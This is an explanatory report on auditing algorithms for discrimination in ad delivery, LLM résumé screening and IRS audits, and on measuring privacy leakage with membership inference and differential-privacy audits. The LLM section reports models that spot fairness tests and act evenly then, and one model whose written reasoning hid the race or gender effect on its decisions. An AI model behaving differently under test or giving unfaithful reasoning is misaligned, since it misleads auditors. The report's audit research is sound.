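*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested whether differences in qualifications could explain gender skew in Facebook's delivery of job advertisements. It compared advertisements for pairs of jobs that had similar requirements but different shares of men and women in their workforces. For example, 98% of Domino's delivery drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. In all three runs, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advertisement than for the Instacart one. Delivery was also skewed in every run for pairs of software engineering jobs and pairs of sales jobs.

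The advertisers' instructions explained part of the skew. In these runs the researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the advertisement. When they asked it simply to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of three runs for each kind of job. (Whether such skew breaks the law on job advertisements is a separate question.)

On LinkedIn, only one of nine runs showed a statistically significant gap. Small samples weaken this as evidence of equal treatment, since LinkedIn showed each sales advertisement only 349 to 521 times. With 400 showings per advertisement, a gap of less than about 7 percentage points would not be significant.

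Other researchers have extended the design. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) reports racial skew in the delivery of paired ads for public and for-profit colleges. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) used paired campaigns to test a later change to Meta's system.

### Language models that screen applicants

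Language models are easy to test because an auditor can submit the same résumé under thousands of names. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 matched pairs each, based on about 6,000 real US job postings. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, accepted white-named applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named ones, with a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43. The researchers say this gap is larger than the one among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points after adjustment. The model's gap is about the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report as their main result.

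None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results were not significant after correcting for the number of models. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias. This is plausible, but only one model in the sample dates from 2023, so there is little evidence about that generation as a whole.

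Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found much larger gaps when they made the prompts more realistic. They told every model not to discriminate, and with a bare prompt the gaps were small. They then added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, grew from about 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. The three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's description.

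Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Vohra and Ravikiran, by contrast, found almost no effect of race or sex. They sent 40,726 requests to five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking the models to rate applicants, accept or reject them, or rank them in groups of four. The tests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Applicants with Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.092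 before correction. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to that of race or sex.

The researchers also added disparities of known size to the triage rankings. They could reliably recover the larger ones, but not disparities as small as those in dispute.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found a weakness in side-by-side tests. When four applicants had files that were identical or differed only in a hobby, the models ranked them as equal every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They therefore based their ranking results on sets of applicants with varied qualifications, which the models rarely identified as tests.

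Keita and colleagues found a gap favoring men, the opposite of most of Gao and colleagues' results on gender. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Their second experiment used the same descriptive words for both sexes. A male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior HR expert.

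These findings can all be correct. A model may recommend women for interview more often and still estimate lower salaries for them, and Karvonen and Marks showed that a model that looks fair under one prompt can look biased under another. An employer therefore learns little from a test that finds no bias in the underlying model. The auditor needs to test the model with the employer's own instructions, job descriptions and cut-off.

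### Objections

A name can signal class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from names, but Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their own design cannot separate the two. Testing a different signal of race helps. Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of an alumni group, either at historically Black Howard or Morehouse or at mostly white Georgetown or Emory. The models they tested favoured the Howard and Morehouse groups. Colleges also differ in prestige, but race was probably at least part of the cause, because the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using separate data.

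The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects the assumption behind matched-pair tests that an experimenter can change a person's race while keeping the rest of the person the same. According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), she argues that this is the wrong way to detect discrimination in both law and social science. She and the philosopher Lily Hu develop the argument in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), where they argue that race and sex are made up of social relations and meanings, rather than being separate traits that merely cause them. If so, there may be no such thing as the same applicant with a different race. For example, if a Black engineer's résumé lists a society for Black engineers, leaving it on the white version creates a very unusual applicant, while deleting it changes the applicant's experience.

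Auditors can still use name-swap tests even though changing a name does not change anyone's race. The tests measure how a system responds to a name, and an employer has no good reason to want different answers for Emily and Lakisha. Finding no gap is weaker evidence of fair treatment than finding a gap is of discrimination, because other details in an application can stand in for race. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, warn that common black-box methods reveal only the effects of inputs that a model receives. A tool that deletes names before scoring would show a gap of zero in every name-swap test, even if it used postcodes in a way that disadvantaged applicants of one race.

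Invented applicants may also differ from real ones. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes a more realistic test, which altered signs of race and gender in applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district and found moderate disparities. Even a more realistic test covers only one step of hiring; as Vecchione and colleagues point out, a study of callbacks leaves out the interview and who saw the job advertisement.

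In the 1990s, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that matched tests can appear to show discrimination even when an employer applies the same standard to everyone. Suppose an employer hires anyone who clears a certain bar, and two groups are equally good on average in whatever the auditor could not match, but the first group's standard deviation is twice as large. If the auditor uses weak candidates, whose average is one of the first group's standard deviations below the bar, about 16% of the first group and 2% of the second will clear it. With strong candidates, whose average is the same distance above the bar, about 84% of the first group and 98% of the second will clear it. The employer seems to discriminate against the second group in the first test and against the first group in the other. An auditor can check for this by using candidates of several different strengths.

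With a language model, the auditor controls everything in the application, so hidden differences between applicants are less of a problem. But the cut-off for acceptance still affects whether a test finds discrimination. Suppose a model scores Black-named résumés one point lower out of 100 and the employer accepts scores of 80 or more. The name then changes the decision only for résumés that would score between 80 and 81 under a white name, and a test with résumés that score around 60 or 95 would find no gap. This may partly explain why a gap returned when Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only the top 10%. Auditors should compare scores directly if they can see them, and otherwise test plenty of résumés close to the cut-off.

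## What can be measured when race or sex is not recorded?

To compare selection rates, an auditor has to know which group each person belongs to, but organisations often don't record this. US credit card and car loan companies are not allowed to require applicants to state their race, though they may invite applicants to volunteer it for compliance checks (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, *Fairness Under Unawareness*, 2018). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does not collect data on race. Where an organisation does ask, many people decline, which is one reason race was missing for most of the pymetrics applicants.

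Discrimination is hard to notice without data on race or sex. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a customer a loan. The customer cannot see whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women, and the bank may not know either.

### European rules on sensitive data

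The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, according to the list accompanying the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* in an online edition. Sex is not among them, so a European auditor can record sex under the ordinary data protection rules but needs an exception to record ethnicity.

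The AI Act of 2024 provided an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for the companies that develop high-risk systems (providers). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, which also covers the organisations that use these systems (deployers) and the providers and deployers of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must also restrict access to the data, prevent other parties from obtaining them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

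Lawmakers argued over how strict the test should be. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged them to allow such processing only where strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the final agreement restored that standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still pending in July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

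Article 4a permits organisations to look for bias but does not require the newly covered ones to do so. Other parts of the Act do require this of providers of high-risk systems, but the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for many systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The article is also of little obvious use to outside auditors, because it names only providers and deployers, and its ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a company from relying on it to give auditors ethnicity data. An outside auditor would probably need a different legal basis or have to ask the company to run the calculations.

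### Estimating race from a surname and an address

US auditors often estimate race instead. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person belongs to a racial group, given their surname and area:

P(race | surname, area) = P(surname, area | race) × P(race) / P(surname, area)

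No census table lists every combination of surname, area and race, so BISG assumes that surname and area are independent among people of the same race. The first term on the right then splits into two that the census does supply:

P(surname, area | race) = P(surname | race) × P(area | race)

Suppose that 12% of a country's people are Black, that a certain surname is three times as common among Black people as among others, and that a Black person is four times as likely as anyone else to live in a certain neighbourhood. Without knowing someone's name or address, we would put the odds that they are Black at 12 to 88. The surname multiplies the first number by three and the neighbourhood multiplies it by four, which gives 144 to 88, or a probability of 62%. The surname alone would give 29% and the neighbourhood alone 35%.

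The independence assumption is rarely exactly true, partly because relatives share surnames and often live near each other. Some researchers add first names, which identify Black Americans better than surnames do. An auditor can use first names in the same formula to estimate sex.

### Likeliest group or weighted average?

An auditor can use these probabilities to assign each person to the most likely group, often leaving out anyone whose highest probability is below a threshold such as 80%. Alternatively, the auditor can count each person partly in each group, so that someone with a 62% probability of being Black adds 0.62 to the count of Black applicants and 0.38 to the count of non-Black applicants.

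Both methods can be badly wrong. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from a rich neighbourhood, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, and 100 from a poor neighbourhood, 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The auditor knows only the neighbourhoods and their racial make-up. The first two lending policies below come from Chen and colleagues, and the other two extend their example. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours group A.

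| Approval rates | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area 100%, poor area 0%, for both groups | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich area: A 70%, B 80%. Poor area: A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Rich area: A 80%, B 70%. Poor area: A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |
| A 60%, B 40%, in both areas | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

Under the first policy, the likeliest-group method puts everyone in the rich area in group A and everyone in the poor area in group B. It therefore counts 30 approved applicants from B as members of A, and 30 rejected applicants from A as members of B. The method tends to overstate a gap when approval rates are higher in the areas where A is concentrated, which is common because income varies by neighbourhood. It can understate the gap when the lender treats neighbours of different races differently, as in the last row.

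The error of the weighted method follows a simple formula:

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, A | Z)] / Var(A)

Here Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, A is 1 for members of group A and 0 for others, and Z is the information used to estimate race. The covariance measures whether members of group A are approved more often than other people with the same Z, and E is its average over all applicants. In the last row, the covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042 in each area. Dividing by the variance of A, 0.25, gives 16.8 points, so the method estimates a gap of 3.2 points when the true gap is 20.

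The weighted method is therefore exact if neighbours of different races fare equally well, and it understates the gap if the disadvantaged group does worse than its neighbours of other races. This is a serious weakness in a test for discrimination, since a lender that rejects people because of their race will treat such neighbours differently.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on public mortgage records, which include race, after estimating race from location alone. The likeliest-group method generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while the weighted method tended to understate it. The US consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case that ended in a $98 million fine for a car lender, and critics objected that the method exaggerates disparities.

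### Reporting a range

A more cautious auditor can report every disparity consistent with the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) developed this approach, known as partial identification, in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*.

Under the second policy in the table, the auditor can see that 73 of the 100 applicants in the rich area got loans. Of those applicants, 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B, so A received between 43 and 70 of the loans. In the poor area 27 people got loans, and anywhere from none to all of them could belong to A. Group A therefore received between 43 and 97 of the 100 loans, and B received the rest. The gap could be anything from 14 points in favour of B to 94 points in favour of A.

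In general, if a share p of an area's people belong to a group and a share r of its applications succeed, the share of people who both belong to the group and succeed lies between these limits:

max(0, p + r − 1) and min(p, r)

The range narrows when area predicts either race or the decision well. Under the first policy, everyone in the rich area succeeded and everyone in the poor area failed, so the only possible gap is the true gap of 40 points. In real data, area seldom predicts either this well, and the range often includes zero. An auditor who wants a narrower range has to add an assumption and defend it.

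### Who gets a tax audit in the United States

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), first released in January 2023, estimated racial disparities in whom the IRS audits without records of taxpayers' race. After a 2021 executive order told federal agencies to assess racial equity in their programmes, Treasury economists worked with a Stanford team on the study (Stanford HAI, 2023). The researchers analysed about 148 million anonymised tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits.

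Elzayn and colleagues estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. Kallus and colleagues' method gave a range too wide to establish which group the IRS audited more often. Elzayn and colleagues instead calculated two figures that should lie on either side of the true difference in audit rates: the weighted gap, and the slope of a straight line fitted to audit rates against the probability of being Black. The slope estimates how much the audit rate differs between a probability of zero and one.

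The slope's error also has a formula:

slope = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

In the IRS case, b is the estimated probability that a taxpayer is Black. The slope overstates the racial gap in audit rates if, within each race, taxpayers with a higher b face more audits, for example because they are poorer. The weighted gap understates it if, among taxpayers with the same b, Black taxpayers face more audits. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

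The researchers tested both conditions using the race that about 2.5 million taxpayers reported when they registered to vote in North Carolina. The conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for those claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Records from six other states gave similar results. North Carolina may still differ from the country as a whole, but this evidence is much stronger than what most studies that estimate race have.

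The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when it audited only about 0.5% of all returns. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the EITC, which attracts more audits, but in the researchers' main breakdown this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Among EITC claimants alone, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates* reported that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims and faced 43% of the audits of claimants.

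### The design choice behind the gap

Software selected most of the EITC returns that were audited, and race was not one of its inputs. To find the cause of the racial disparity, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which revealed errors on returns that the IRS would not normally have examined. They then simulated different rules for choosing which 1.45% of EITC claimants to audit, matching the actual audit rate.

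| Rule for choosing returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| IRS practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total of unreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total of unreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

These are weighted estimates, and the slope method gives larger gaps in the same directions. The rules based on actual errors are benchmarks. No agency could use them, because an agency learns the errors only by auditing.

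The main design choice was what the software looked for. The IRS's main program for selecting EITC returns targeted wrongly claimed credits, which often involve a child who does not qualify. The researchers estimated that 27% of Black claimants and 16% of other claimants had made an error about a dependant. But the claimants who owed the most tax were mostly hiding business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Software that looked for all unreported tax would have selected more of them.

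Prediction errors also contributed to the gap, which was wider when based on predicted overclaims than on actual ones. The birth records the IRS used to check children's eligibility more often lacked the father's details when a Black taxpayer claimed the child.

Changing the target would raise costs, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The researchers calculated that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, though the agency might have to audit fewer people in the short term.

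### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. That September the IRS (2023) told the Senate Finance Committee that its own work had broadly confirmed them. It promised far fewer audits by mail focused on credits and changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It also planned to pilot two other selection methods.

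The responsible IRS division cut the number of EITC audits it opened by 53% in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (TIGTA, 2025), a report by the agency's inspector general. This spared many Black taxpayers an audit, but auditing fewer people does not by itself make selection more even. For example, halving the 2014 audit rates for EITC claimants would reduce them to 1.50% for Black claimants and 0.52% for others, without changing the ratio between them.

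The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024. One of its pilots tests the study's suggestion to look more closely at business income. But TIGTA found in May 2025 that the agency had no results yet on racial disparities and had set no measurable goal for reducing them. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its selections every year.

*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, found a further problem in how the IRS judged its audit selection software. The IRS counted an audit as successful if it changed the tax due, even when the only reason for the change was that the taxpayer had not replied. IRS officials said Black taxpayers were less likely to reply, so planning based on past results could direct more audits towards them without any evidence that they had broken the rules. GAO made six recommendations, including checking the software for demographic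 bias. The IRS accepted all six, but GAO's website still lists them as open, with the latest updates from January 2025.

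## How is privacy leakage turned into a number?

A privacy audit compares records in a model's training data (members) with similar records outside it (non-members). The developer can know exactly which records are which, whereas Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate each taxpayer's racial group. The auditor tries to sort the records using only the model's behaviour, then checks the guesses against the truth. If the auditor has set up the test properly, the results also give a minimum value for epsilon (ε), which measures the strength of a differential privacy guarantee.

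### Membership inference as a test

The auditor gives every record a score. The simplest score is the model's loss on the record, a measure of how far the model's answer is from the correct one. Training reduces the loss on members (the records in the training data), so a low loss is a sign of membership. The auditor sets a threshold and flags every record with a loss below it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members flagged. A higher threshold raises both rates.

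Many researchers have summed up an attack by its accuracy, the share of records it sorts correctly when half of them are members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed that this measure can be misleading. The researchers trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and kept another 25,000 as non-members. An attack based on loss sorted 60% of the pictures correctly, but only 48% of the pictures in the lowest 1% by loss were members, even though membership should be most likely there. The attack did well on the 1% of pictures with the highest loss, all of which were non-members. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 0.1% of non-members, it flagged no members.

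Accuracy can also hide a serious leak. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while another has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

False positives matter most when members are rare. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people against a hospital's model, and the hospital trained the model on the records of 1,000 of them. An attack that flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members would flag 100 members and 990 non-members, so any one flag would probably be wrong. If it flagged the same share of members but only 0.01% of non-members, it would flag 100 members and about 10 non-members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

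The loss-based attack does badly by this measure partly because some pictures are easy for any model, whether or not it trained on them. Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA, accounts for this. The attacker trains shadow models, some with the record and some without it, and fits a bell curve to each group's losses on that record. The next step is to check which curve better matches the target model's loss on the record. LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), many researchers still regard it as the best black-box attack at such rates.

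### From an attack to epsilon

A true positive rate describes one attack, whereas differential privacy limits every possible attack. A training process is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by no more than a fixed amount:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training process, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible outcomes, such as all models with a loss below 2 on a certain patient's record. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for rare failures, often 0.00001. If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference. If we ignore δ, a record can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 2.7 when ε is 1, and by nearly 3,000 when ε is 8.

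Developers usually obtain such a guarantee with DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss on small batches of records. DP-SGD limits how much each record can influence each adjustment (clipping), then adds random noise. A mathematical proof converts the amount of noise into an upper bound on ε.

The noise makes models less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Models without privacy protection exceed 99% accuracy on it. The best model with an ε of about 1 reached 60%, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. Developers who accept such a weak guarantee may hope that the true ε is much smaller than the proved one, which an audit can test.

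To connect the definition to an attack, let S be the set of outcomes in which the attack flags a certain record. If D contains the record and D′ does not, the probability of S is the true positive rate under D and the false positive rate under D′. Substituting these gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

Every attack on a differentially private process must obey the upper inequality, so an attack with a high ratio of true to false positives proves that ε is at least a certain size. The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, which gives a matching formula for the records that the attack does not flag:

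ε ≥ ln[(1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)]

An auditor can use whichever bound is larger, as *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) does.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a certain record and 1,000 without it. The attack flags the record in 100 of the 1,000 cases where it is a member and in 10 of the 1,000 where it is not. If δ is close to zero,

ε ≥ ln(0.10 / 0.01) = ln 10 ≈ 2.3

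This is only a point estimate, because luck could have raised the number of true positives or lowered the number of false ones. Auditors usually allow for luck with Clopper–Pearson limits, which come directly from the binomial distribution. The lower 95% limit for 100 in 1,000 is 8.2%, and the upper limit for 10 in 1,000 is 1.83%. Taking the less favourable end of each range gives

ε ≥ ln(0.0821 / 0.0183) ≈ 1.5

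The auditor can therefore be at least 95% confident that ε is 1.5 or more. If ε is 1.5, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that someone was in the data could become about 82% sure after seeing some outcomes.

The number of tests also caps the lower bound an audit can give. Even if the attack had made no mistakes in the 2,000 cases, the same limits would give a lower bound on ε of only 5.6. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) also reports this maximum. An audit of this size therefore could not show that a process with a claimed ε of 8 had broken its guarantee.

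### A published guarantee that failed its audit

Auditors call the record they add or leave out a canary. In the earliest such audits, researchers trained a model hundreds or thousands of times with the canary and as many times without it. With enough runs, these audits can be very precise. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports tight estimates on standard datasets, and Modi and colleagues put the best lower bounds within about 30% of the proved upper bounds.

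An audit can also refute a guarantee if its lower bound is above the claimed upper bound. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) refuted the guarantee for Backpropagation Clipping, a newly published training method. Its developers had released code that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy, and they claimed a guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001.

The auditors made a canary by giving a picture of a digit the wrong label and drawing a checkerboard pattern in one corner. A model is unlikely to give that label with any confidence unless it has memorised the picture. They trained 100,000 models on the standard set of 60,000 digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus the canary, and flagged every model with a loss on the canary below 2.64.

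They flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of those trained without it. If ε were 0.21, as claimed, that false positive rate should come with no more than about 216 true positives. Confidence limits that would fail in fewer than one in ten billion audits put ε above 2.79, over 13 times the claimed figure. The mislabelled picture was an extreme case, but the guarantee of differential privacy covers every possible record, so one failure refutes it.

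The auditors then found the mistake in the code. The noise must be proportional to the largest effect any one record can have on an adjustment. The software divided that effect by the number of records in a batch, although an earlier step had already accounted for batch size. Each batch had 4,096 records, so the noise was 4,096 times too weak. The developers accepted the finding and began adding more noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate.

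Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other software, and later work suggests that errors are common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations. They ran each program twice with the same random numbers, on datasets that differed in one record, and compared its internal values at each step. This method can locate a mistake, whereas an attack on the finished output reveals only that there is one. It also needs far less computing, but the auditor must have the code.

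### Many canaries in a single run

Tramèr and colleagues trained more than 250,000 models in 50 hours on eight graphics processors. They calculated that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. Training even 1,000 models is practical only because digit classifiers are small, and few developers of a large model could afford to train it twice.

Auditors had already tried to use fewer training runs by planting many canaries in one model and counting how many were flagged. But canaries in the same model can affect one another's scores, so an auditor cannot treat them as separate experiments. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) proves that a version of the method is valid.

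Their auditor prepares a set of canaries and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. The developer trains the model once. The auditor then scores the canaries, guesses that those with the highest scores were in the data and those with the lowest were not, and makes no guess about the rest. (A high score here means a stronger sign of membership, such as a lower loss.)

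Before training, the odds that a given canary is in the data are even. If δ is zero, differential privacy stops the trained model from shifting those odds by more than a factor of e^ε, so the chance that any guess is right is at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

The maximum chance that a guess is correct is 73% when ε is 1. Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor is no more likely to get a high total of correct guesses than if each guess independently had this maximum chance of being correct.

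For example, suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. A 90% success rate corresponds to an ε of ln 9, or about 2.2. To allow for luck, the auditor finds the largest ε at which 90 or more correct guesses would happen at most 5% of the time, which gives a lower bound of about 1.6.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. For claimed ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they measured lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. They had white-box access to every step of training, and their canaries were artificial adjustments to the weights, which are easier to detect than planted pictures. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% when ε was 8.

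### What the single run costs

If the training code is correct, a measured 3.5 against a claimed 8 could mean that the proof is too pessimistic or that the audit is too weak. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, showed that much of the gap can come from using a single run. Many-run audits approach the true ε if the auditor uses the right datasets and enough runs. One-run audits may never do so, even with the best possible guesses. Keinan and colleagues illustrate this with three simple programs that provide no differential privacy at all:

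- A program publishes one randomly chosen record from its data. The auditor learns about one canary and has to guess blindly about the others.
- A program publishes all its data with a small probability, and otherwise nothing. If that probability is 1%, a single run usually reveals nothing, and the best auditor averages only 50.5% correct guesses.
- A program publishes only whether the number of canaries in its data is odd or even. Someone who knew about every canary but one could work out the last, but the auditor does not know about the others and learns nothing useful.

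The last problem, interference, is especially serious for DP-SGD because each adjustment adds together the effects of many records. In a simulation with a true ε of about 2, Keinan and colleagues assigned each canary its own weight in the model, so that no two overlapped, and got an average lower bound of only 0.49. When they assigned eight canaries to each weight, interference increased, but the auditor could make more confident guesses and the bound rose to 0.62. They also proposed telling the auditor the right answer after each guess, which makes later guesses easier. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) examines when one-run audits are feasible, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) looks for canaries that disturb one another less.

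### Stronger one-run audits

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, recovered much of the lost power by using each canary's score directly. Earlier methods discard information in the scores, as when Steinke and colleagues reduced each one to a guess of "in" or "out". Each score is the sum of thousands of noisy measurements, one for each training step, so the scores of included canaries form one bell curve and those of excluded canaries form another. The auditor estimates the two curves and calculates ε from how far apart they are.

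They compared their method with one by Steinke and colleagues and a 2025 method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri. They also planted three coding errors in software with a claimed ε of 8. An audit catches an error only if its lower bound on ε is above 8.

| Training software | ε by calculation | 2023 method | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
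| Records sampled twice as often as planned | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |
| Half the necessary noise | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |

The 2023 method, by Steinke and colleagues, missed all three errors, including one that raised ε to 22. The 2025 method detected two, and the new one detected all three. But the new method is valid only if the scores follow bell curves, which the 2023 method does not assume. The scores fitted bell curves well in this experiment, and the planted errors did not change the shape of the curves, though other errors might.

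All these figures come from white-box audits. An auditor who can only plant ordinary records and test the final model detects much less leakage. In *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025) planted 5,000 canaries among 45,000 other CIFAR-10 images. Steinke and colleagues' method gave an average lower bound of 0.16, and a stronger membership attack raised it to 0.21. Across several smaller training sets, the best average was about 0.5.

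Liu and Xiong report that their black-box method matches audits with thousands of runs. It trains the model on synthetic canaries and an artificial matching task, both designed to make membership easy to detect. This is a strong test of the training code, but the resulting model has no other use. They also offer a version that runs alongside ordinary training and slightly reduces the model's performance.

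Some published lower bounds are also too high. Auditors often try many thresholds, or many numbers of guesses, and report the best result, which is partly luck, so a stated confidence of 95% no longer holds. Steinke and colleagues acknowledged that they had done this. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results of earlier audits and got valid bounds that were 5% to 93% smaller. Without a correction, the audits exceeded the proved upper limit up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed, each time wrongly indicating a fault in correct software. Auditors can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on separate data, as Tramèr and colleagues did with 2,000 models that they then discarded.

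### Why a low result is not a certificate

A measured ε near zero does not confirm a privacy guarantee because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, a different canary might have exposed a leak.

Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious-looking records during training, and showed that the proven upper bound on ε stays the same. They tested the filter against a wide range of published audits that plant pictures (canaries) in the training data and test the final model. The measured lower bound on ε fell to about zero, and the model lost little accuracy. The filter also reduced the measured leakage from canaries they designed to get past it. Either the filtered process is much more private than anyone has proved, or the existing canaries are too easy to filter out, and the audits can't show which.

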